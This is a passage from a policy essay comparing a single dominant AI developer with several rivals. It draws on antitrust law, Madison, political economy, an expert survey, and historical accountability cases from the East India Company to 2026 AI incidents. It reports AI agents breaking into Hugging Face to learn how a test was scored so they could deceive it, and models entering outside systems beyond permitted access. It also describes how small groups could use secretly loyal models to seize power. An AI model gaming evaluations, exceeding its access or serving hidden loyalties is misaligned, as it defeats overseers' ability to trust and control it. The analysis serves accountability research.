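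Lehane may be right about those talks, but agreeing to slow down is different. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 government statement allows rivals to share technical information about cyberattacks, but doesn't necessarily cover agreements on how fast they develop AI or when they release it. The Justice Department can review a specific plan in advance, and the head of its antitrust division has offered to meet any developer with a concern.

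Holland & Knight says a US law on joint research gives only partial protection and suggests that Congress might have to create a safe harbour, a category of agreements that the law would protect. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, describes a narrower proposal to protect joint research by companies with a market share below 25%. That could exclude the companies whose speed matters most.

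A law that set the limit directly would avoid much of this difficulty, because companies that slow down to obey it haven't made an agreement with one another. It would also make someone answerable for the pace. Voters could blame the legislature for a limit that was too loose, and a regulator could punish a company that broke it. A private agreement under a waiver would at least put the limit in writing for someone to examine, but the companies that wrote the limit would also decide when to relax it.

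### One project instead of several

Armstrong and colleagues favour encouraging teams to merge. A single project could decide to stop without needing an exemption or having to trust its rivals. With only one developer, both extra terms in Gan's calculation disappear, so that developer would accept a month of delay for a 0.25-point reduction in hazard, just as three coordinated developers would.

A merger works only if it includes everyone in the race. Under the no-information formula, the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two national projects with an enmity of 1, because both products are 2. Merging the American developers could therefore achieve little if it made the contest with China more hostile.

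Developers that are able to stop may also not want to. In Gan's model, coordinated developers accept a 6% risk of catastrophe because they weigh only their own losses, and a private monopolist would do the same. A public project might weigh everyone's losses, but only if the government running it still answered to the public.

A single project would also remove the rivals that could expose or replace it. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Qureshi that she is sceptical of a single project modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. She also worries about international bodies that would bring all AI development into one institution. She prefers something like Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, with a governing body that contracts work to several competing developers.

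Gan's model partly supports that preference. In it, a common rule binding three developers produces the same pace as merging them, so the need to slow development is a weak reason to have only one developer. The rule is harder to maintain than a merger, because a developer that secretly broke it would improve its odds of winning. However, each of the other two would have a strong reason to report the breach.

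## How a single firm could escape every check, and how rivals prevent it

If all the developers merged, the resulting company would have no rivals. Courts and governments would still exist, and even a very rich company needs thousands of people to come to work and do as they're told. Their cooperation is a check on its power, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will weaken it. The case that one firm is the greater danger rests largely on the possibility that AI will remove this check when no other company is strong enough to act as another.

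### Power that needs people to obey

In August 1991, Soviet officials who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to storm the Russian parliament building, but the commanders of the elite units they needed refused. The coup collapsed within three days. Employees have sometimes stopped companies too. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

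Refusal often fails. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989 and went to prison for it, while other commanders carried out the order. Refusal works best when a plan needs so many people that somebody will almost certainly object. Suppose each person involved has a 0.5% chance of refusing in a way that stops or exposes the plan. If the plan needs 1,000 people, there is only a 0.7% chance that none of them does so. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs 20 people, the chance rises to 90%, though each person is exactly as principled as before. (People copy one another, so the real contrast would be less extreme.)

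80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. With enough capable AI, a small group could run something that large without convincing a workforce that the project was acceptable. The leaders might get there without planning to, by automating one department after another over some years to save money, until nobody who would have objected was left.

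### How a small group could use AI to seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a few people, or even one, might exploit this change. They worry about heads of state and military officers as well as the leaders of AI companies.

One way to escape every check is to use AI systems that are loyal to particular leaders instead of to the law. A head of government might openly commission military systems that obey him personally, or someone at a developer might secretly train a model to behave normally while favouring its maker. 80,000 Hours adds that a secret loyalty could pass from one generation of models to the next. A government that bought all its AI from one company might then have to search for hidden loyalties with that company's own tools. If the company had a rival, inspectors could use the rival's models instead, and the rival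 would employ people who knew where to look.

A small group could also gain an advantage by keeping the best model to itself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are most worried about abilities such as hacking, persuasion, strategic planning and weapons design. A company could sell a weaker model to everyone else and use the stronger one for all of these at once. If a competitor had a model nearly as good, the government could use it to defend its networks and to check the leading company's claims. This protection depends on how close the competitor is, and one that is two years behind may be no help.

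Both routes are easier when AI replaces people who might object. An automated security department won't report misconduct to a journalist, and an automated army won't refuse an order to deploy unless someone has designed it to.

Designers could train AI systems to refuse such help. Under Anthropic's published constitution, its Claude models are to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. This might replace some of the human refusal lost when AI takes over people's work. But whoever trains a model can usually train the refusal away, so outsiders would need a way to check that it was still there.

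Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, so the argument relies on extrapolation. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that mature democracies almost never have coups, and that a group that seized one government would still be far from making all the world's important decisions. But a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading other forces not to intervene, so a group might not need an entire army of loyal machines.

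The number of developers that supply the army may matter more here than the number in the market. If one company's model ran every military drone, four other developers would offer little protection.

### What goes when the last rival goes

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, or they can stay and complain. A single firm's customers can still complain, but the firm has less reason to listen because they can't go anywhere else.

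Staff would also lose leverage if only one company did frontier work, because a researcher who resigned in protest would probably have to give up that kind of work altogether. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees could credibly threaten to leave partly because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Others had earlier left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, a competitor. But employees may not use their leverage on the public's behalf. OpenAI's staff used theirs to bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed.

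Hirschman also noticed that competition can reduce the pressure on a bad organisation. The customers who care most about quality tend to leave first, and those who remain complain less. If the hospitals that ask difficult questions about safety all move to a careful developer, a careless one may be glad to lose them. Rivals therefore discipline a developer only if it can't earn enough from the customers who don't ask such questions.

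When there is only one firm, the main thing a regulator loses is the ability to compare firms. If that firm says a safety test takes six months, an official has little basis for disagreeing, unless a competitor does the same test in two. In England and Wales, where each water company has a local monopoly, the authorities can object to a merger because it would leave the regulator with fewer companies to compare. But comparison helps little when all the companies fall short together, and it didn't prevent widespread sewage spills.

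A single firm also exposes everyone to the same mistake. In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. If every frontier developer had a 2% chance each year of a fault that stopped its model from working, a single firm would mean a 2% chance each year that everything fails at once. With five independent developers of equal size, the chance that at least one fails would be about 10%, but each failure would affect only a fifth of the work. The average loss would be the same, and a complete failure would be extremely unlikely.

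Shared suppliers reduce this advantage. If all the developers use one cloud that has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of a complete failure is about 3% with one developer and 1% with five.

A corrupt leader is a harder case, because someone who seizes power takes more than their own firm's share of it. Suppose each firm's leader has a 2% chance of attempting to seize power, and an attempt succeeds 80% of the time if there are no rivals. With a single firm, the risk of a successful seizure is then 1.6%. With five firms, the chance of at least one attempt is 9.6%, so the overall risk is higher unless rivals cut the chance of success to below about 17%. Having more firms therefore makes the world safer only if rivals are much better at stopping an attempt than courts, governments and staff would be without them.

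### Madison's conditions for a useful division

James Madison, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), explained how rivals in government might check one another. Hamilton had warned that a few people can combine more easily than many, but he and Madison both wanted power divided between branches of government. Madison thought written limits on each branch weren't enough. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition," meaning that officials in each branch also needed the means to resist the other branches and personal reasons to do so.

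Madison argued that each branch should have a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. They should also depend on the others as little as possible for their pay. If judges relied on the legislature for their salaries, he wrote, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal".

AI developers meet the condition about appointments fairly well, since OpenAI doesn't choose who runs Google. They meet the condition about pay less well, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon all finance developers whose models compete with their own.

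Madison accepted that other branches would appoint judges, because judges who hold office permanently soon stop feeling dependent on whoever chose them. By the same reasoning, a developer may feel little dependence on an investor whose money it has already received and who has no votes. A contract for computing power that comes up for renewal next year is a much greater threat to the developer's independence.

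The developers have few formal ways to resist one another. No company can veto a competitor's release as a US president can veto a bill. A company can publicise a fault, hire away staff, or lobby for a rule that would stop the release, but each of these depends on someone else taking notice.

Madison thought the legislature would naturally dominate the other branches, so he wanted to split it into two chambers and strengthen the executive. By that reasoning, a developer that is well ahead should face tighter limits than the others. Madison also relied on the federal and state governments to control each other, which gave citizens what he called a "double security". The state lawsuits against OpenAI are a modern example.

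His argument also applies to trusting a single well-meaning company to protect the public. He wrote that one way to protect a minority from an unjust majority is to create an authority independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler. He considered this a precarious safeguard, because such an authority might side with the majority or turn against both. He preferred a society with so many separate interests that an unjust majority would seldom form. That reasoning counts against a single firm, but it gives little support to a group of five, because it depends on there being many interests.

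Madison called dependence on the people the primary control on government and treated rivalry between branches as an "auxiliary" precaution. The public can't vote out the head of an AI company, so people who expect competition to keep AI developers in check are relying on rivalry more than he did.

### When dividing power makes things worse

Economists have since worked out more exactly when dividing power helps. *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) models politicians who can use public office to enrich themselves, and voters whose only threat is to remove them. Separating the executive from the legislature protects voters if the two have conflicting interests and must both agree on policy. In one arrangement, one body sets taxes and the other decides how to spend the money, so the first gains little by raising taxes for the other to waste.

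Dividing power protects voters only if the bodies that share it need each other's agreement to act. In *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, an earlier version of the study, Persson, Roland and Tabellini warned of a common pool from which each body can take without the other's permission. Dividing power can then leave voters worse off than if one body held it all.

A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates both results. An official controls a budget of 100 each term and can keep some of it. He values each term at 0.8 of the one before, so taking r every term is worth r/(1 − 0.8), or 5r. Taking the entire budget once and losing office is worth 100. Voters therefore have to let him take 20 a term, because if they allowed him any less, he would do better to take everything and leave.

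Now suppose there are n officials, each of whom takes x a term and can draw on the budget alone. An official who decides to take everything gets what the others leave, which is 100 − (n − 1)x. To keep all of them honest enough to want another term, voters have to allow each one an amount that satisfies:

5x = 100 − (n − 1)x

So x = 100/(n + 4), and the total loss is n times that.

| Who controls the budget | Loss that voters must tolerate each term |
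|---|---|
| One official | 20 |
| Two officials, each able to draw on it alone | 33 |
| Five officials, each able to draw on it alone | 56 |
| Two officials who must both agree, and can share what they take | 20 |
| Two officials who must both agree, and cannot share it | Close to 0 |

In the last row, an official who would get none of the money has no reason to risk losing office over it, so even a modest salary is enough to make her refuse. If the two officials can privately agree to share the money, they behave like one official and the loss goes back to 20.

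Persson and colleagues also found that a well-designed separation of powers helps voters obtain information. Voters usually don't know what a public service ought to cost. If one body exaggerates the cost, a competing body that knows the true figure has a reason to correct it. Similarly, a rival AI developer might correct a company that exaggerates how long a safety test takes.

### Which case AI developers resemble

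AI developers resemble different rows of the table depending on the danger. Each can decide alone whether to release a risky model, and the public's capacity to absorb accidents is something like the common pool. Adding developers may then increase the loss, for much the same reason it can worsen the race to develop AI.

A seizure of power is closer to the last row. A developer that tries to take control of a country faces rivals that have no formal veto but can help the government resist, and none of them wants to be ruled by a competitor. This is probably the best argument for having rivals, and it applies to the most permanent of the harms. This check fails if one developer gets so far ahead that the others can't resist, or if it offers them a share of the power.

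The same formal veto may also work or fail depending on what its holder wants. *Making Rules Credible* (Streb and Torrens, 2009) models governments that borrow before elections to look competent. In the model, the executive can't take on new debt without the legislature's permission. If the same party controls both, the legislature also wants that party to win the election, so it approves the borrowing. If the opposition controls the legislature, it refuses.

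The veto also fails if the executive can ignore the approved budget without anyone noticing. Streb and Torrens distinguish a formal veto from an effective one, which requires the ability to monitor and enforce. A rival developer that suspects wrongdoing but can't see inside the company lacks even a formal veto. Streb and Torrens also acknowledge that divided government can force the most competent party to share power with a less competent one. A world with five developers may likewise include some that are worse at safety than the best one would have been alone.

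### How experts rank the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the *Delphi method*, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk on which they claimed expertise, the experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were over the next five years.

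The experts estimated an 18% chance that the centralisation of power would have a catastrophic result under existing practices. It scored 3.47 out of 5 for severity, just below the three risks that tied for first at 3.49. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

*Competitive dynamics*, the danger that developers or states will cut corners in a race, was one of the three risks in first place, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe. The difference from power centralisation is much too small to be meaningful, because the 95% intervals are about 12% to 25% for power centralisation and 12% to 22% for competition.

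When the experts assumed that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition fell to 7%, but the chance from centralised power fell only to 11%. One expert called centralised power perhaps "the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often in the best position to benefit from it. If the experts are right, the danger from rivalry is easier to reduce than the danger from concentration, which would be a reason to keep rival firms and regulate how they compete.

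The survey is limited evidence for that conclusion. The researchers didn't specify the precautions, so the experts may have imagined quite different ones. People who volunteer to answer questions about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and 79% of these experts came from Europe or North America. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do.

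The 18% figure is the chance of any "catastrophic" outcome, including more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy, so it is not the chance that a company takes over a government. The survey also didn't separate one company from several, so an expert who feared five linked companies would have given the same answer as one who feared a single firm. The ranking is therefore decent evidence that specialists take concentrated power seriously, but it doesn't show which form they think is worse.

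### Whether rivals would actually resist

Several companies might join forces instead of checking one another. 80,000 Hours imagines a scenario in which one American developer automates AI research in 2029, with competitors, including some in China, only months behind. The US government, afraid of losing to China, combines American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2035, without a coup, executives from two companies are steering every major decision.

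The example is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely such an outcome is. But it describes a plausible way for competition with China to end competition among American developers, by leading the government to merge them. Chinese developers are still rivals after the merger, but they can't check how an American council treats Americans.

Rivalry can also weaken a company's refusal to cooperate with a government, as it did in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. A company that won't allow its models to be used for mass surveillance is somewhat like a general who won't send in his troops, but a government with several suppliers can soon replace it. A developer with small profits may find it especially hard to refuse a large contract that a rich monopolist could afford to turn down.

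Even firms that compete on price have little reason to expose a practice they all follow, just as legislators don't block borrowing that helps their own party. Firms are more likely to resist a rival that threatens to dominate them, because that is when their interests conflict most.

A single firm might draw more resistance than a linked group would. Hamilton thought people would watch a lone holder of power more closely. Governments, armies and other industries would all have something to lose to a dominant AI company. 80,000 Hours notes that most powerful people also have an interest in preventing extreme concentration, since they could lose out to their rivals. A government may also eventually take back power from a company that seems too strong, as Britain did from the East India Company. A group of five might alarm people less, because each member could point to the other four as proof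 that it wasn't dominant.

Even when a firm's power is visible, resistance can come too late. European states formed seven coalitions against revolutionary and Napoleonic France, and the first five lost. They could keep trying because they still had their own armies. Similarly, to resist a single AI firm, a government would need to be able to run its courts, defend its networks and command its soldiers without the firm's systems. It could then cut off the electricity to the firm's data centres, but it would have to act while its hospitals and tax offices could still manage without them.

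## How single firms and groups of firms have been held to account in practice

Britain took back the East India Company's power 93 years after the company became the ruler of Bengal. To tell whether that is slow, we need to compare it with what happened to other single firms and to groups of firms. For each case, we ask whether people could identify who was responsible, whether the firm or group explained itself, who judged it, what followed, and how long it took.

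### Three dominant companies

The East India Company was a London trading business with an army that came to outnumber Britain's own. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, which in practice made it the government. A famine began there in 1769. Contemporaries thought it killed a third of the population, though some historians now put the number much lower. The company kept collecting taxes, and in 1772 its governor in Bengal, Warren Hastings, told the directors in London that revenue in 1771 had been higher than before the famine.

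Everyone knew that the East India Company governed Bengal. Parliament investigated Robert Clive, who had conquered Bengal for the company and made a fortune there, but in 1773 the House of Commons declared that he had done his country great service. Ministers gained real leverage only because the company was close to bankruptcy and needed a £1.4 million loan. Parliament imposed some supervision in 1773 and created a government board to oversee the company in 1784. The House of Lords began trying Warren Hastings, the company's former governor-general, in 1788 and acquitted him in 1795.

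Parliament was not an impartial judge of the East India Company, because many members owned its shares and, for several years from 1767, the company paid the government £400,000 a year. The people of Bengal, whom the company ruled, had no vote. Parliament reduced the company's privileges when its charter came up for renewal, ending its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833. But the company kept governing until 1858, when Parliament transferred its powers to the Crown after a major rebellion.

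Standard Oil was harder to identify, although it refined about 90% of American oil by 1880. It secretly owned some refiners that pretended to compete with it, so one firm looked like several. In 1892 Ohio's Supreme Court ordered the group's Ohio company to leave the trust that controlled it, and the owners eventually moved control to New Jersey, where the law suited them better. The journalist Ida Tarbell published a detailed history of the company's methods between 1902 and 1904, and the federal government sued in 1906. The founder, John D. Rockefeller, gave evidence in 1908 but recalled very little.

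In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil into 34 companies. Each shareholder received shares in all of them, so the court had more or less turned a single firm into a linked group. The FTC reported in 1917 that the new companies still mostly kept to their own territories, and it partly blamed their common owners. Rockefeller became much richer as the shares rose. New rivals had already reduced Standard Oil's share of refining to under two-thirds by the time of the judgment, so competition caused some of the loss of dominance that people usually credit to the court.

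Federal and state regulators oversaw AT&T throughout the decades when it ran most of the American telephone system. The US Justice Department sued it in 1949 and settled in 1956 without breaking up the company. The department sued again in 1974. This time a smaller company, MCI, which wanted to sell long-distance calls, was also suing AT&T and supplied evidence of how AT&T had obstructed it. In 1981 the Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged the Justice Department to drop its case because the armed forces relied on AT&T's network. William Baxter, who ran the department's antitrust division, refused. AT&T agreed to a break-up in January 1982 and gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984.

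The break-up of AT&T is probably the best evidence that a government can break up a company it depends on. But AT&T was unusually easy to divide, since its local networks could keep working under new owners, and it never had the means to resist a court order. Both American break-ups relied on monopoly law, so neither is a precedent for breaking up a company that is dangerous but has not violated that law.

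### Two groups of companies

In December 1953 the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss research linking smoking to lung cancer. A few weeks later they published a joint statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to help pay for research and cooperate with public health authorities. Instead, they cast doubt on the evidence for the next four decades.

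Smokers and their families brought more than 800 claims between 1954 and 1994. They won only two at trial, and appeal courts overturned both. Smokers usually knew which brand they had smoked, so they could identify the company responsible. But the cigarette companies argued that smokers had chosen the risk, and they spent so much on lawyers that most claimants gave up. A monopolist could have done the same. But the group was stable because each company knew that an admission by any of them would hurt them all.

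The tobacco companies' cooperation ended partly because one of them broke with the others. American states began suing in 1994 to recover what they had spent on treating smokers, and insiders leaked documents. Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, settled with several states in 1996. A year later it admitted that nicotine was addictive and agreed to hand over internal papers. The four largest companies settled with 46 states in November 1998 for about $206 billion over 25 years, and closed the joint bodies that had promoted their version of the science. Prices rose by 45 cents a pack that month, so smokers paid for much of the settlement.

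In 2006 a US federal judge found that tobacco companies had run a joint scheme to defraud the public, under a law that Congress had written for organised crime, though no executive went to prison. The case shows that a court can treat a group of firms as one actor when it can be proved that they shared a plan.

The companies behind the 2008 financial crisis had no shared plan. Lenders made mortgages that many borrowers couldn't repay, banks packaged them into securities, and rating agencies called many of the securities safe. This illustrates the problem of many hands, because each company depended on work that another had done badly. A commission appointed by Congress interviewed more than 700 witnesses and blamed nearly everybody involved, including regulators. Four of its ten members disagreed with the conclusions.

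The banks had paid $243 billion in fines and settlements by early 2018, according to analysts at the investment bank Keefe, Bruyette & Woods, including $76 billion from Bank of America. The two largest rating agencies, S&P and Moody's, settled with the US government and the states for a combined $2.2 billion or so, less than 1% of the banks' total. Some cases took a very long time to resolve, and the Swiss bank UBS agreed to pay another $1.4 billion in August 2023. Because most of the cases ended in settlements, courts rarely decided who had done what.

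Most individuals escaped punishment. The *Financial Times* counted 47 bankers worldwide who had received prison sentences by 2018. Iceland accounted for 25 of them and the United States for one, a Credit Suisse trader who had hidden losses. The count leaves out several dozen people from smaller American banks. Prosecutors not knowing whom to investigate can't fully explain this. When the commission's records became public in 2016, Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff found that it had referred nine named people to the Justice Department and that prosecutors had charged none of them.

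An earlier American crisis is further evidence that prosecutors can win convictions even when there are hundreds of institutions to investigate. More than a thousand savings banks failed in the 1980s and early 1990s, and prosecutors won over 1,000 convictions. William Black, a regulator at the time, attributes this largely to effort, because the regulators sent prosecutors thousands of criminal referrals and their successors sent very few after 2008. The savings bank frauds were also simpler, since an owner who loots his own bank can't as easily claim that he believed in what he was doing.

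### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In 2026, AI agents under test or in use at several developers entered the systems of real organisations. The most serious known case involved one developer and one main victim. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other companies, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

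The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an internal alert on 19 July led the company to the evidence a day later. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its part on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. It then brought in outside advisers and said its own safety committee would review the findings.

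On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page report, based partly on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. The outside review was useful because it changed the explanation. OpenAI had said in July that its models were trying to get the answers to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers, and had attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could deceive it.

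However, OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July, and it left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. The agents' behaviour had begun to go wrong in May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of this. The outside review established a lot about what the agents did, but it didn't cover most of the period in which people could have stopped them. Those earlier weeks matter more to anyone who, like Thompson, wants to assign personal responsibility.

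Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, then wrote to Sam Altman, calling OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and complaining about the redactions in its report. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he asked 16 questions, with answers due on 1 October, and requested internal documents. Senators from both parties had sent separate enquiries by 11 September, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

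At a hearing he held on 30 September, Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public reporting of incidents. The senators agreed on no next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Up to that point, OpenAI had explained itself to a forum that could question and criticise it, but it had chosen most of the consequences itself, such as pauses in training.

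California has gone furthest towards imposing consequences. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, first demanded information from OpenAI about a series of incidents. On 16 November he sued the company for misleading the public about safety and for creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. He wants a court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models and to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also complains that no one can know the full extent of OpenAI's violations because the company is not open enough.

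The fines could be small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If a court counted 80 violations for each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, while OpenAI says it spends over $500,000 a day searching its records for such incidents. The court might instead count each misleading statement or each customer as a violation, which would make the penalty far larger, but any orders to change OpenAI's testing would probably matter more. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

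CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". A firm that held AI power alone couldn't make that defence. The defence hasn't prevented the suit, but the complaint about being singled out has some force, because Bonta's figure of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI itself. Other developers may conclude that they will have less to answer for if they look less hard for incidents or disclose less of what they find.

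### One contractor and four developers

OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its review on 23 July, found three incidents by the next day, and on 27 July notified the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. It published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

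All three incidents had happened in tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for several developers. The models had internet access although their instructions said they had none. Anthropic told Irregular on the same day as the affected organisations, and Irregular says it notified the other relevant developers in late July. They made the matter public at very different speeds:

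- **Anthropic:** 30 July
- **OpenAI:** 4 August
- **Meta:** 5 August
- **Google:** 18 September

Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), the company saw no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. The model had stopped by itself each time. Google also told Bloomberg that it had notified the three companies and the authorities. In Bovens's terms, it may well have answered to those most directly concerned while leaving the public out. But its customers had no chance to judge whether the checks had worked, which is questionable when the model stopped only after getting into another company's system.

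The companies also described the cause differently. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between the two companies and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Irregular said that no model had escaped from a secure environment and that it had no open problems, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites someone familiar with the matter, who said that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

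That account makes it hard to blame only one side. If nobody had decided who would check the internet connection, Irregular could assume that a developer wanted it on, and the developer could assume that it was off. Anthropic concedes that either company could have caught the problem by testing the connections beforehand or reading the records more carefully. So this is a case of several companies skipping the same easy precaution rather than a responsibility void.

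The separate announcements also misled people about what had gone wrong. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that four developers losing control of four models seems to be evidence of how capable the models are, whereas one badly configured test is better evidence of how developers manage a supplier. On the day Google came forward, Irregular publicly confirmed that the incidents all came from one issue. Each developer could describe its own incident accurately and still leave out what readers most needed to know, which was that the incidents shared a cause.

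Irregular had some reason to be discreet, since the developers are its customers. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among them, and reports that investors valued Irregular at $450 million in 2025. It's not clear that this commercial interest explains its discretion, though, because testers usually owe their customers confidentiality.

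This is the clearest recent example of a tie between developers making accountability harder, but the same tie also helped expose the fault. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search, and that search found a problem that affected three other companies. A single developer would have had to discover the problem without a rival's example, and the public would have had only that company's word for what it found. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic did not find a fourth incident, which dated from January, until August.

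A public body can also contribute to an accident. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator of AI models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute said that the attempts had failed and it had found no harm. Britain would rely on the same institute for expertise if it ever wanted to judge Anthropic for a similar accident.

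Several developers can at least face the same questions together. British MPs questioned executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about the safety of their agents, as LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* describes. If MPs hear that one company informed the public within a week, they can ask another why it took nearly two months to do so.

### The Australian Medicare portal

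The incident with the slowest notification did not involve a shared contractor. On 19 June an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending gained access to non-public data in a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Almost 100 pages of emails and messages, which a minister released to the Australian parliament on 23 November, show how OpenAI reported the breach. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, and the company told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses to receive security tips from the public.

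Staff saw OpenAI's email about a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials nine days after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public in late September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported his assurance that the agent was not believed to have reached personal information. The government therefore added roughly two weeks to the twelve that OpenAI had taken.

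At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the company's response "was not good enough". He said it had wanted to establish more facts first, but had since learned that it was better to tell people early. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon's explanation is reasonable for a delay of a few days, but much less convincing for four weeks in which the weakness stayed open to anyone else who found it.

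OpenAI has apologised, and TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that the apology also covered several other Australian services. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The Australian government set up a taskforce and considered whether the breach had broken the law. It plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

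OpenAI was clearly the developer responsible for the breach in Australia, and it had no other company to blame. It informed Services Australia about four weeks after learning of the breach, whereas Google took about seven weeks after learning of the incidents in Irregular's tests to inform the public. But Services Australia was not told until nearly three months after the breach itself, and clear responsibility did not shorten that delay.

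### The cases side by side

The answers for all eight cases, as they stood at the start of December 2026, are:

| Case | Was the actor identified? | Did it explain itself? | Who judged it? | What followed? | How long did it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Yes | To Parliament | Parliament | Supervision, then loss of its monopolies and powers | 8 years to the first controls, 93 to the last |
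| Standard Oil | Partly, as it hid some holdings | Reluctantly, in court | State and federal courts | Break-up into 34 companies | About 30 years from dominance, 5 from the federal suit |
| AT&T | Yes | To regulators and in court | Regulators and a federal court | Break-up by settlement | 9 years from the second suit |
| Tobacco companies | Yes | Misleadingly, for decades | Juries, states and a federal court | $206 billion settlement, no prison | 45 years from the joint strategy |
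| 2008 lenders, banks and rating agencies | Companies yes, individuals seldom | To a commission and regulators | Regulators and prosecutors, mostly by settlement | $243 billion from banks, few prison sentences | Up to 15 years |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes, after OpenAI traced its agents | Yes, with omissions | Senators so far, with a California case pending | Lawsuit, no ruling | 8 days to an admission, 4 months to the California suit |
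| Tests run through Irregular | Companies yes, fault disputed | In separate, partial accounts | No one forum for the shared fault | Changes to testing | About 4 months from Google's incidents to its confirmation |
| Medicare portal | Yes, once OpenAI reported it | Yes, late | A parliamentary committee | Apology, planned legislation | 83 days to tell the government |

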